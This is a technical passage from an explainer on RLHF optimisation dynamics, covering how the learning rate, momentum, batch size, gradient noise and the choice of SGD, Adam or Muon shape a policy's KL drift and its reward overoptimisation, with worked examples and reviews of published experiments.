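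Copying "learning rate 0.01, momentum 0.9" from an optimiser that averages gradients to one that sums them gives ten times the movement and a hundred times the predicted drift. With a momentum of 0.99, the predicted drift would be ten thousand times what it was with averaging. Multiplying the learning rate by 1 − μ when switching from averaging to summing keeps the movement the same. To check which convention a library uses, a developer can run its optimiser for 200 updates with a constant gradient of 1 and μ = 0.9, then divide the total movement by the learning rate. The result is 1,910 for summing and 191 for averaging.

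With exact, constant gradients, momentum only changes λ. The policy reaches the same rewards at the same drifts, but earlier or later in training.

Adam's momentum has even less effect in this setting. Adam corrects its two moving averages for starting at zero, so they equal g and g² from the first update. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about η per update, whatever β₁ is. The drift is still quadratic in ηT, but Adam's updates depend on the signs of the gradient's entries and not their sizes. Like the natural gradient, Adam may therefore trace a different curve from SGD.

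ηT roughly limits how far Adam can move any one parameter, so it is useful for comparing published recipes. At their peak learning rates, InstructGPT's recipe allows each parameter to move a total of 0.010 to 0.10, the synthetic-feedback recipe allows 0.010, and AlpacaFarm's allows 0.016. These limits are much closer than one would expect from the learning rates and update counts. Policies trained with the same ηT can still drift by different amounts, because each model has its own Fisher matrix.

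### How well the law fits language-model training

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They set the KL penalty to 0.001, which they thought had very little effect for most of the run. For much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the initial policy. When policies of different sizes shared a reward model, their plots of score against the square root of the KL were roughly parallel lines.

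Bai and colleagues give an explanation close to the derivation above. For a small change in the policy, KL grows quadratically, while reward should grow linearly because the initial policy has not been optimised for this reward and so is unlikely to be at a maximum. They conclude that most of RLHF may take place where this small-change approximation holds. But in the normal example, the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of the drift even at 182 nats, so a straight line on this plot does not show that the policy has changed only a little. Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward, which Mroueh later proved for reward distributions without heavy tails.

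Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, drift grew approximately with the square of the number of PPO steps, as the law predicts when successive updates point in similar directions. Drift would grow more slowly if sampling noise dominated the steps. Proxy scores eventually rose roughly linearly with d, but the curves bent at low drift, which is puzzling because a small-change approximation should work best there. Gao and colleagues tried to fit a formula to the proxy scores but did not find a satisfactory one.

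The 6-billion-parameter policy drifted less than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy after the same number of steps. This is consistent with the law because g and F differ between models, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. A developer who moves to a larger model should measure its drift instead of reusing the old model's number of updates.

The two experiments support the predicted effect of the number of updates and the link between reward and distance. Neither compared learning rates, so they don't show that doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of updates.

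*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports more recent measurements from training looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In a successful run on school mathematics problems, KL from the initial policy grew from 0.013 to 0.084 nats and the gradient norm, |g|, stayed near 0.6. In an unsuccessful run on harder problems, the norm stayed near 0.1 and KL reached only 0.003 nats. Under SGD with equal ηT and similar Fisher matrices, a gradient six times as large should produce 36 times the drift. The measured ratio is 28, but the tasks differed, so the near match may be a coincidence.

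Four further runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ fit the law less well. Their KL was near 0.0002 for update counts from 94 to 421, but the law predicts about twenty times as much drift after 421 updates as after 94. The runs used different tasks and starting checkpoints, which could hide the trend. Drift this small may also be hard to distinguish from numerical differences in the probabilities.

### Why low reward variance slows a run

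A reward model can only move a policy by scoring some of the policy's responses higher than others. If every response the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even when all of those responses are bad.

If rewards under the initial policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting by λ raises the expected reward by λσ² and produces a drift of λ²σ²/2. At a learning rate of 0.01 and σ = 1, a policy takes 200 updates to drift 2 nats, and its reward rises by 2 points. With σ = 0.1, the same drift takes 2,000 updates and raises the reward by only 0.2 points.

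Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general result for rewards between −1 and 1. The length of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

6Lγ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the response length and γ measures how strongly the logits depend on the parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, this upper limit falls by a factor of 100.

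If rewards are compressed by the same factor on every prompt, a higher learning rate can compensate. Adam does this automatically because its updates don't depend on the gradient's overall scale. Neither remedy helps when some prompts have much lower reward variance than others, because both rescale the whole batch's gradient, and the low-variance prompts still contribute almost nothing to it. Three of the seven text-generation datasets that Razin and colleagues examined contained many such prompts. Higher learning rates, different sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. Brief supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better. For some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the examples let reinforcement learning reach about 95% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

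In 2025, Razin and colleagues extended the argument from single gradients to whole runs. They proved that as the initial reward variance falls, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. An eightfold cut in variance at least doubles this lower limit on training time. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps.

They then tested the idea with sampled gradients, training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models put on a common scale. After one pass through the prompts, a reward model's initial variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them very similar scores, and it raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models with higher variance.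 When training continued long enough, however, policies trained on the imperfect proxies stopped improving sooner, and their gold reward sometimes fell. Slow progress against a reward model therefore doesn't mean that the model is inaccurate.

### Where the law breaks down

The law assumes that the gradient and the Fisher matrix hardly change, but successful training changes both. Suppose a policy initially gives equal probability to two responses to a prompt, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. If one parameter controls the difference between their logits, g and F both start at 0.25. The table compares the law's predictions with the result of many very small, exact gradient steps.

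| ηT | Predicted drift (nats) | Actual drift (nats) | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 160 | 200 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.49 |

The law works well at first and then fails completely. Reward cannot rise by more than 0.5 on this prompt, and drift cannot exceed 0.69 nats. As A's probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero and further updates have almost no effect. The 2023 proof by Razin and colleagues covers this case, because a policy that almost always gives the same response has almost no reward variance. They think the problem is unlikely to matter much for language models, whose outputs are rarely so predictable. But Bai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning makes those outputs much less varied, so the policy may approach this limit on individual prompts late in a run.

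Large steps also break the rule that drift depends only on ηT, the product of the learning rate and the number of updates. In the same example, a single step with η = 16 raises A's probability to 0.98, with a drift of 0.60 nats. Many small steps with the same ηT raise it to 0.92, with a drift of 0.41 nats. The single step drifts further because it uses the initial gradient for the whole distance, while the small steps get smaller as the gradient shrinks.

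Drift can also grow faster than the law predicts. Suppose the initial policy's rewards follow an exponential distribution with variance 1, which has a heavier upper tail than the normal distribution. Under natural-gradient training, λ = 0.45 gives a drift of 0.22 nats, but λ = 0.9 gives 6.7. Doubling the cumulative step size multiplies the drift by 30 instead of 4, because rare responses with very high rewards become common.

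For these reasons the law is most reliable over short stretches of training. Zhang and Ba also assume that the gradient and Fisher matrix are nearly constant, but only over a limited number of updates. A developer can check the law by plotting the logarithm of drift against the logarithm of ηT, which should give a slope close to 2. A lower slope could come from shrinking gradients, sampling noise or a KL penalty, and the plot alone does not identify which. If the slope is well above 2, a stopping point predicted from earlier drift will come too late, so the developer needs to act sooner.

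## What changes when gradients are estimated from samples

A gradient estimated from a batch of responses equals the exact gradient plus sampling noise. Although the noise averages to zero, the random steps it causes still move the policy away from its starting point, and that movement counts as drift.

### Drift from a random walk

Write each estimated gradient as g + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ/B. Here B is the number of responses in the batch and Σ is the covariance for a single response. Suppose that g, F and Σ stay nearly constant and that each response contributes to only one update. After T SGD updates,

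Δθ = ηTg + η(ξ₁ + … + ξ_T).

The next step is to substitute this into ½ΔθᵀFΔθ and average over the noise. The products of g with ξ vanish because the noise has mean zero, and the products of noise from different batches vanish because the batches are independent. The result is

expected drift ≈ ½η²T² gᵀFg + ½η²T tr(FΣ)/B,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The part with T² is the signal drift, which is all that exact gradients produce. The part with tr(FΣ) is the noise drift. It grows only in proportion to T, as in any random walk, because random steps partly cancel. The expected reward gain is still ηT|g|² to first order, so noise drift brings no reward.

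With sampled gradients, drift depends on the learning rate η and the number of updates T individually, not just on their product. If a developer fixes ηT at λ, the signal drift is also fixed, but the noise drift is ½λ(η/B) tr(FΣ). Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates therefore halves the noise drift. Since η = λ/T, the noise drift also equals λ² tr(FΣ)/(2BT), where BT is the number of responses used in the whole run. A higher learning rate changes the reward–drift curve because it reaches the same expected reward with fewer responses but more drift.

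### A worked example

Suppose a policy can move in 1,000 independent directions, F is the identity matrix, and the exact gradient has length 0.1. The noise has a variance of 1 in each direction, so tr(FΣ) is 1,000. Every run below has a cumulative step size of 10 and an expected gain of 0.1.

| Settings | Updates | Responses | Signal drift (nats) | Noise drift (nats) | Total drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
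| η = 0.001, B = 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| η = 0.0005, B = 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| η = 0.001, B = 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| η = 0.001, B = 10, summed momentum of 0.9 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Noise matters most early in a run. In the run with η = 0.001, B = 10 and no momentum, the first 1,000 updates produce 0.005 nats of signal drift and 0.05 of noise drift. The two become equal after 10,000 updates. On a log-log plot, total drift would start with a slope of 1 and approach a slope of 2. The roughly quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues saw without a KL penalty suggests that signal dominated most of their runs.

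The noise also changes the total drift at which gold reward appears to peak. Suppose that gold reward depends only on the signal drift, because the noise does not favour the responses that the proxy overrates, and that it peaks at a signal drift of 0.5 nats. A plot against total drift would then show the peak at 1.0 nat for η = 0.001 and at 0.75 nats for η = 0.0005. A developer who found the peak with the higher rate, then halved the rate but still stopped at 1.0 nat, would train past the peak, to a cumulative step size of 11.9 instead of 10.

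Noise can also change the reward through curvature. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected reward, noise adds ½η²T tr(HΣ)/B to the gain. This term is likely to be negative, because random changes to a policy that already writes sensible text will probably make it worse. With a curvature of −0.02 in every direction, noise lowers the reward by 0.01 in the run with η = 0.001 and B = 10, which is a tenth of the expected gain. In the momentum run, it lowers the reward by 0.1, which is the entire gain. Proxy and gold reward can have different curvatures, so the same noise may lower one more than the other.

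### Momentum does not remove the noise

Because summed momentum of 0.9 makes every gradient count about ten times, the momentum run behaves like plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. It covers the same distance along the gradient in a tenth of the updates, with a tenth of the responses to average out the noise. (Including the start-up effect, the total drift is 5.4 nats and not 5.5.)

If the optimiser averages gradients instead, a momentum of 0.9 hardly changes the drift. With η = 0.001 and 10,000 updates, the total stays at about 1.0 nat. Averaging reduces the noise variance of a single step to a nineteenth, but it also spreads each batch's noise over several updates. Neighbouring steps therefore share much of the same noise, and almost all of each batch's noise eventually reaches the parameters.

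### What determines the amount of noise

The covariance Σ depends on the policy, the reward and how the program computes advantages. In a plain policy gradient, each response contributes its advantage A times ∇ log π. If the size of the advantage is unrelated to ∇ log π, and g is small compared with the noise, Σ is approximately the Fisher matrix F multiplied by the average of A². The noise is then largest in the directions where a small parameter change moves the policy furthest. Σ also changes during training because F does.

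Subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 11 and 10, and one parameter controls the difference between their logits. Without a baseline, a single sampled response gives a gradient estimate of either 5.5 or −5, and the average is 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, both responses give exactly 0.25, so the estimate has no noise. In practice, baselines are less effective because prompts have many possible responses and the training program must estimate the expected reward.

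GRPO estimates the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. When the signal is weak, this gives a noise variance about G/(G − 1) times that of a perfect baseline, where G is the group size, after correcting for the slight shrinkage of the gradient. A group of 2 doubles the variance, but a group of 8 adds only 14%. GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can give too much weight to uninformative groups. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model produces very little signal when it scores all the responses to a prompt almost equally, but the division enlarges even meaningless differences between those scores.

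PPO's value function, or critic, can reduce noise further by estimating the expected reward partway through a response. It can also introduce a bias if its estimates are wrong. A larger batch reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged, and biased steps accumulate in a consistent direction, so the drift they cause grows with T². Wei and colleagues describe the combined effect by the expected cosine of the angle between an estimated and an exact gradient,

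c / √(1 + ν/B),

where c is the cosine for the estimator's average gradient and ν is its noise variance divided by that average gradient's squared length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with batches of 4 to 4,096 responses. PPO generally did better with small batches. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at about 1,000 responses, and drew level with versions that relied on it less. Their theory also gives an upper bound on gradient variance that grows in proportion to response length, so a policy that learns to write longer answers may get noisier gradients.

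*S2T-RLHF* (2026) reports drift more directly. At a raised learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, KL grew rapidly over the first 500 updates when each response's reward was divided among its tokens. KL stayed lower with standard RLHF and with a method that divided the reward among sentences. The paper attributes the difference to amplified variance, but a stronger signal would also increase KL. The comparison by Amini and colleagues described earlier is a better test, in which a less noisy KL estimator produced more reward at the same drift.

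### Scaling the learning rate with the batch size

At a fixed ηT, noise drift depends on η/B, so doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should leave the drift unchanged. This is the linear scaling rule for SGD. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) explains the rule by comparing two updates on batches of n responses with one update on all 2n at twice the learning rate. Both procedures sum gradients over the same responses with the same weights. They differ only in that the two-update version computes its second gradient after the first update has moved the parameters slightly.

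A stochastic differential equation expresses the same idea for many small steps. If s = ηt measures training time after t updates, SGD approximately follows

dθ = g ds + √(η/B) Σ^(1/2) dW,

where W is a continuous random walk. The settings enter only as η/B. Raising the learning rate and batch size together therefore leaves the equation unchanged, and the program just solves it in coarser steps. The approximation fails when those steps become so long that the gradient changes appreciably within one of them.

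Adam needs a different rule because it divides by the typical size of the gradient. For one parameter, the average squared gradient is gᵢ² + Σᵢᵢ/B, so when noise dominates, Adam's denominator is proportional to 1/√B. Quadrupling the batch halves the denominator, which doubles the average step along the gradient. Also doubling the learning rate makes that step four times as long, so the developer can take a quarter as many updates. Adam's learning rate should therefore grow in proportion to √B. Hilton and colleagues found that on 16 video games, this rule preserved performance across batch sizes much better than the linear one.

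Ideally, the developer also raises Adam's decay rates to the fourth power when the batch quadruples, so that its moving averages cover the same number of responses. This changes β₁ from 0.9 to 0.66. Hilton and colleagues consider this adjustment much less important than the change in learning rate and omitted it from most of their experiments.

Increasing only the batch size reduces noise drift under SGD and leaves signal drift unchanged. Under Adam, it increases signal drift but leaves noise drift unchanged, because the learning rate fixes the step size and noise makes up most of each step. If an Adam run has 0.5 nats each of signal and noise drift, quadrupling the batch size with the same learning rate and number of updates raises signal drift to 2.0 nats and doubles the reward gain. At a total drift of 1.0 nat, the reward gain is about 19% higher than with the smaller batch. But the full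 run now drifts 2.5 nats instead of 1.0, so a stopping point set as a number of updates for the smaller batch will come too late.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the square-root rule by training a 30-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with GRPO and Adam, making one update per batch. From 512 to 8,192 responses per batch, accuracy followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of responses used. At 16,384 the rule failed, and the model needed 60% more responses to reach the target accuracy. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate raised the number needed by 67%. Eight responses to each of 128 prompts gave similar results to 16 responses to each of 64, so the relevant batch size is the total number of responses. The experiment supports the rule for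 progress per response, but does not show that the runs had equal drift or that the rule preserves gold reward.

### The critical batch size

Both rules work only below the critical batch size, above which larger batches bring diminishing returns. This is usually estimated by the gradient noise scale, tr(Σ)/|g|², the batch size at which signal and noise contribute equally to the squared length of the gradient estimate. In the worked example, the noise scale is 100,000 responses. A similar ratio, tr(FΣ)/gᵀFg, gives the total number of responses at which signal drift equals noise drift. The two ratios are equal in the example because F is the identity matrix, but they can differ in a real model.

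A developer can estimate the noise scale from gradients at two batch sizes. The average squared length of an estimated gradient is |g|² + tr(Σ)/B, so two batch sizes give two equations. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a study of language-model pretraining, uses the solution due to McCandlish and colleagues:

tr(Σ) ≈ (|ĝ_small|² − |ĝ_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

|g|² ≈ (B_big |ĝ_big|² − B_small |ĝ_small|²) / (B_big − B_small).

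With batches of 64 and 512, the squared lengths in the worked example average 15.635 and 1.963. The second formula subtracts 1,000.64 from 1,005.12, so an error of half a per cent in either figure could cancel the difference of 4.48. The pretraining study averaged both quantities over 4,096 batches before dividing one by the other.

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The squared length of the gradient, averaged over a whole batch, was within 4% of what pure noise would give, so they could establish only a lower limit for the noise scale, about 60,000 responses. Their updates used 64 or 512 responses. If the estimator has no bias, the formula from Wei and colleagues gives an expected cosine of at most about 0.03 for 64 responses and 0.09 for 512, so each update is almost perpendicular to the exact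 gradient.

The gradient lengths that Li, Wang and colleagues recorded also suggest heavy noise. As the batch size B grew from 512 to 8,192 responses, the length fell roughly as B^(−0.47), close to the B^(−0.5) expected from pure noise. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 reduced the length to 0.82 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.71. These figures imply a noise scale of roughly 30,000 responses. No single noise scale fits their PPO runs, because the gradient length levelled off too abruptly at the largest batch.

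The noise scale can also greatly overstate the largest useful batch. With eight updates per batch of newly generated responses, Li, Quan and colleagues estimated critical batches of about 9,300, 4,000 and 1,900 responses as they raised the learning rate for their smallest batch from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and then 10⁻⁵. They attribute the decline to curvature. Under the square-root rule, training with larger batches takes fewer but longer steps, which lose more progress on a curved reward surface. The classical result that the critical batch equals a version of the noise scale assumes that the developer retunes the learning rate for each batch size. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), which studied methods that learn to predict future rewards, also found little correlation between the measured noise scale and the best batch size.

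### Whether noise or signal wins over a long run

Even if each update is mostly noise, a consistent signal can dominate after thousands of them. Li, Quan and colleagues tested this by training models until accuracy halved or the gradient length rose sharply and stayed high, which they counted as failure. They removed PPO-style clipping and the KL penalty, and varied the batch size and learning rate over 21 runs. Halving the learning rate should double the number of responses before failure if accumulated signal is the cause, but quadruple it if a random walk is, because a random walk's distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The fitted increase was a factor of about 1.6, which clearly favours the accumulated-signal explanation. However, the failures were collapses on problems with checkable answers, and overoptimisation against a learned proxy might depend on noise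 differently.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, also found consistent movement in training with verifiable rewards. They fitted a straight line to each parameter's value over time, and for more than 70% of parameters the line had an R² above 0.7. The pattern persisted at other learning rates and batch sizes, and with SGD in place of Adam. These figures are less striking given that a straight line also fits a pure random walk fairly well, with an average R² of about 0.44, but they still indicate more consistent movement than noise alone would produce.

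*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extrapolated a model's movement from its first 75 updates and compared the prediction with the actual parameters at update 500. The cosine between predicted and actual movement was only 0.35, and the predicted movement was 2.7 times too long. Noise in the early updates or a gradual change in the gradient's direction could cause both errors. How noise and momentum shape training is also unsettled outside reinforcement learning. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists both among its open problems.

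### Checking whether updates align

Logs of drift and consecutive KL are enough to check how much of a policy's movement is consistent. The test follows from the small-step formula and does not come from an experiment. Over a window of N updates, compute

R = KL(π_N || π_start) / (√KL₁ + … + √KL_N)²,

where KLₜ is the consecutive KL at update t and π_start is the policy at the start of the window. R is near 1 if all the updates point the same way, because the square roots of the KL divergences then add up. It is near 1/N if the directions are random, because the divergences themselves then add up.

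Suppose that each of 100 updates has a consecutive KL of 0.01 nats. The total would be (100 × 0.1)² = 100 nats if the updates were aligned and 100 × 0.01 = 1 nat if they were random. A measured total of 5 nats gives R = 5/100 = 0.05. Most of this drift comes from signal, even though R is close to the random value of 0.01. When noise dominates individual updates, the noise share of the drift is approximately the sum of the consecutive KLs divided by the total, which is 1/5 here. In the worked example with η = 0.001, B = 10 and no momentum, R is only 0.0002 after 10,000 updates, but half the drift is signal. R therefore has to be compared with 1/N to judge whether a run is mostly noise.

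Momentum can make noise look like signal because neighbouring updates share the same noise. With averaged momentum of 0.9, pure noise gives R of about 19/N. Measuring the KL between checkpoints 100 updates apart mostly avoids this, where N is then the number of intervals between checkpoints. Errors in the individual KL estimates also distort R, so each estimate needs enough responses.

A KL penalty has the opposite effect because it pulls the policy back towards π0. Later updates can then cancel earlier ones, and R can fall below 1/N. Consecutive KL alone would not reveal this cancellation. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, drift in well-tuned runs with a penalty grew quickly at first and then slowly.

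A high R shows only that the updates point in similar directions. They may be improving the responses, exploiting an error in the proxy or following a biased critic. Telling these apart requires measuring gold reward. If R is close to 1/N and the proxy reward is rising slowly, most of the drift is probably noise. Lowering the learning rate and training on more responses should then give more reward for the same drift.

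## Choosing a learning rate and an optimiser: what experiments show

The random-walk calculation predicts that a lower learning rate reaches the same reward with less drift, as long as the run uses more responses. A direct test would be to train policies at several learning rates against the same learned proxy and compare their gold rewards at equal drift. The closest experiments varied the learning rate but plotted reward and drift against training steps, so a gap between two curves may only mean that one run was further along in optimisation.

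### Learning rates with and without a KL penalty

The Pythia experiments in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* come closest to this test. They used RLOO to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. RLOO has no critic and instead compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. Each iteration collected 64 responses and made four passes over them in minibatches of 16.

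Some runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Others replaced it with an entropy bonus, −(β/|y|) ln π(y), where |y| is the response length. This bonus rewards the policy for responses that it gives a low probability. The researchers tried six bonus weights from 0.01 to 0.5. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries.

| Model | Learning rate | Entropy bonus, no KL penalty | KL penalty |
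|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Rapid overoptimisation | Stable |
| 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, better than the initial policy | – |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁶ | Rapid overoptimisation | Stable |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Overoptimisation, no better than the initial policy | – |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimisation | Stable |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable | – |

The 1B model did about as well at 10⁻⁷ with the bonus switched off, so the bonus was not what kept training stable.

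The runs with higher learning rates may simply have moved the policy further because their steps were larger. Each run made about one pass over the dataset while the learning rate fell linearly. If the rate fell to zero, a run at 10⁻⁶ matched the cumulative step size of a full run at 10⁻⁷ in the first 5% of its updates. The runs with lower learning rates may have ended before they could overoptimise.

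Other results suggest that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is not harmful in itself. With the KL penalty, all three model sizes trained stably at that rate, and the 6.9B model drifted only a little. When the researchers reversed the sign of the entropy term so that it penalised improbable responses, the 1B model trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with weights of 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, its win rate was competitive with the KL-penalty run's.

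Without a KL penalty, the 2.8B model overoptimised even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a twentieth of the rate at which it trained well with the penalty. Reversing the entropy term did not help either. At both low learning rates, small weights stalled learning and large ones led to overoptimisation. Each setting had only one run, but one unlucky run is unlikely to explain failure at all six bonus weights. The failures could still share a cause, such as a weaker reward model at that size.

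A falling learning rate does not guarantee that the policy changes less with each iteration. In the runs without a penalty described earlier, consecutive KL rose even though the learning rate was falling. If the gradient and Fisher matrix had stayed constant, each iteration's KL would have been proportional to η², so halfway through a linear decay to zero it would have been a quarter of its initial value. Either the policy became more sensitive to parameter changes, or the updates within each iteration pointed in increasingly similar directions.

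Adam may help explain why the 2.8B model still overoptimised with a clipping range of 10⁻⁴. Clipping shrinks the gradient by removing some tokens from it, but Adam rescales what remains, so the parameters can still move almost as far.

In a related experiment with SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, the 1B model overoptimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with every setting tried but improved at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

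### Higher rates with the penalty left on

*S2T-RLHF* goes in the other direction, with stress tests that raise the learning rate but keep the KL penalty. It trains Gemma-2-9B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Its learning rates are therefore not comparable with those in most of the recipes above, which train all the weights. The default rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the stress tests used 5 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for the first 500 updates.

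As at 8 × 10⁻⁶, drift at the other two rates was fastest when the program divided the reward among tokens. Standard RLHF kept drift tightly controlled even at 10⁻⁵. Tripling the default rate therefore caused rapid drift only in combination with these token-level rewards.

Further runs at 10⁻⁵ included two other token-level methods, ABC and SCAR. Their drift grew while the proxy reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. ABC's KL also began to spike erratically after about 450 steps. The falling proxy reward points to unstable optimisation rather than overoptimisation. Drift also grew in the runs that divided the reward first among sentences and then among tokens, but their reward stayed comparatively steady.

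These runs therefore probably did not all share one curve of proxy reward against drift. But they used the same learning rate and differed in how they divided the reward, and each was a single illustrative run. The researchers compared the quality of the finished policies only at the default rate, so the stress tests do not show whether higher rates reduced true quality.

### Why reward scale affects SGD more than Adam

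An SGD step has length η|ĝ|. *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) notes that the gradient's length can vary greatly between problems and during a run, so the same learning rate can change the policy by very different amounts. Switching to a reward model whose scores are three times as spread out makes SGD's steps three times as long and the predicted drift nine times as large.

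Multiplying every reward by k leaves Adam's step, η × m/√v, unchanged, because both m and √v are multiplied by k. With a KL penalty, however, the reward scale does matter. Maximising kr − β × KL is the same as maximising r − (β/k) × KL, apart from an overall factor of k, which Adam cancels. Under Adam, doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. A developer who changes reward models should put the models' scores on a common scale before reusing β, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on the initial policy's responses.

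The cancellation is also not immediate, because with the usual decay rates m averages over far fewer updates than v. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been constant and suddenly becomes ten times as large, perhaps because the policy has started to produce a high-scoring exploit. Then m catches up quickly but v lags behind, so Adam's step grows from η to 5.2η after 17 updates, and a step of that length produces 27 times as much KL. With β₂ = 0.95, as in InstructGPT, the step never exceeds 1.11η, so averaging squared gradients over fewer updates gives some protection against sudden jumps.

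The small constant ε in Adam's denominator, √v + ε, limits the steps of parameters with tiny gradients. Jordan and colleagues note that a small value such as 10⁻⁸ lets the effective step size grow large, while a value such as 0.1 can leave the adaptive scaling with little effect. The effect of a given ε depends on the size of the gradients, which can be extremely small in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, measured √v across a language model's parameters and found a standard deviation of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning, about 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning.

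For a constant gradient of 10⁻⁷, an ε of 10⁻⁸ shortens Adam's step by 9%, while an ε of 10⁻⁵ shortens it by 99% and makes it almost proportional to the gradient. Adam then behaves like SGD with momentum, so the reward scale affects the step size again.

Libraries can also differ in where they add ε. Kingma and Ba describe one version that adds it after correcting v for having started at zero, and another, slightly faster to compute, that adds it before. With β₂ = 0.999, adding it before the correction in effect multiplies ε by 32 at the first update. For a gradient of 10⁻⁷ and an ε of 10⁻⁸, the first step is 0.91η if ε is added after the correction and 0.24η if it is added before, which implies a 14-fold difference in KL. The gap nearly disappears over the first thousand updates. This calculation covers one gradient size, and the effect on a real model depends on how many of its parameters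 have gradients that small. Developers who move a recipe to another library can check for this difference by comparing drift over the first few updates.

### SGD, Adam and Muon compared

*Where Did My Optimum Go?* (2018), published well before RLHF became common, compared ten optimisers for reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, using PPO and a related algorithm with ten random seeds per setting. Adam and similar methods gave the best results overall with a small, well-tuned learning rate, but they worked only in a narrow range of learning rates and diverged above it. SGD with momentum worked over a wider range.

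Nearly all policies in that study diverged at very high momentum, but the researchers kept the learning rate fixed while they varied momentum. In an optimiser that sums past gradients, as PyTorch's SGD does, raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 also multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. Larger steps could therefore explain the divergence.

Jordan and colleagues trained policies with 800 randomly chosen learning rates in a two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 point and a distant goal worth 10. Performance fell much more sharply above the best learning rate than below it. At high rates, policies often became almost deterministic too early and stayed stuck in poor behaviour for a long time. PPO showed the same sharp drop. If language models behave similarly, too high a learning rate could permanently change what a policy learns as well as how fast it learns, but this evidence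 comes from a very simple task.

Recent comparisons on language models mostly use verifiable rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems with GRPO and removed Adam's components one at a time. RMSprop is roughly Adam without momentum. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, with responses limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Token limit | AdamW | RMSprop | SGD | SGD with momentum |
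|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 27.9 |

(AdamW is Adam with an option to shrink the parameters slightly at each update.)

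Plain SGD did about as well as AdamW, although it needed a much higher learning rate. RMSprop beat AdamW in every row, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Two of the benchmarks are AIME contests with 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.56 points. Adding momentum to SGD lowered accuracy for the two larger models and slightly raised it for the smallest.

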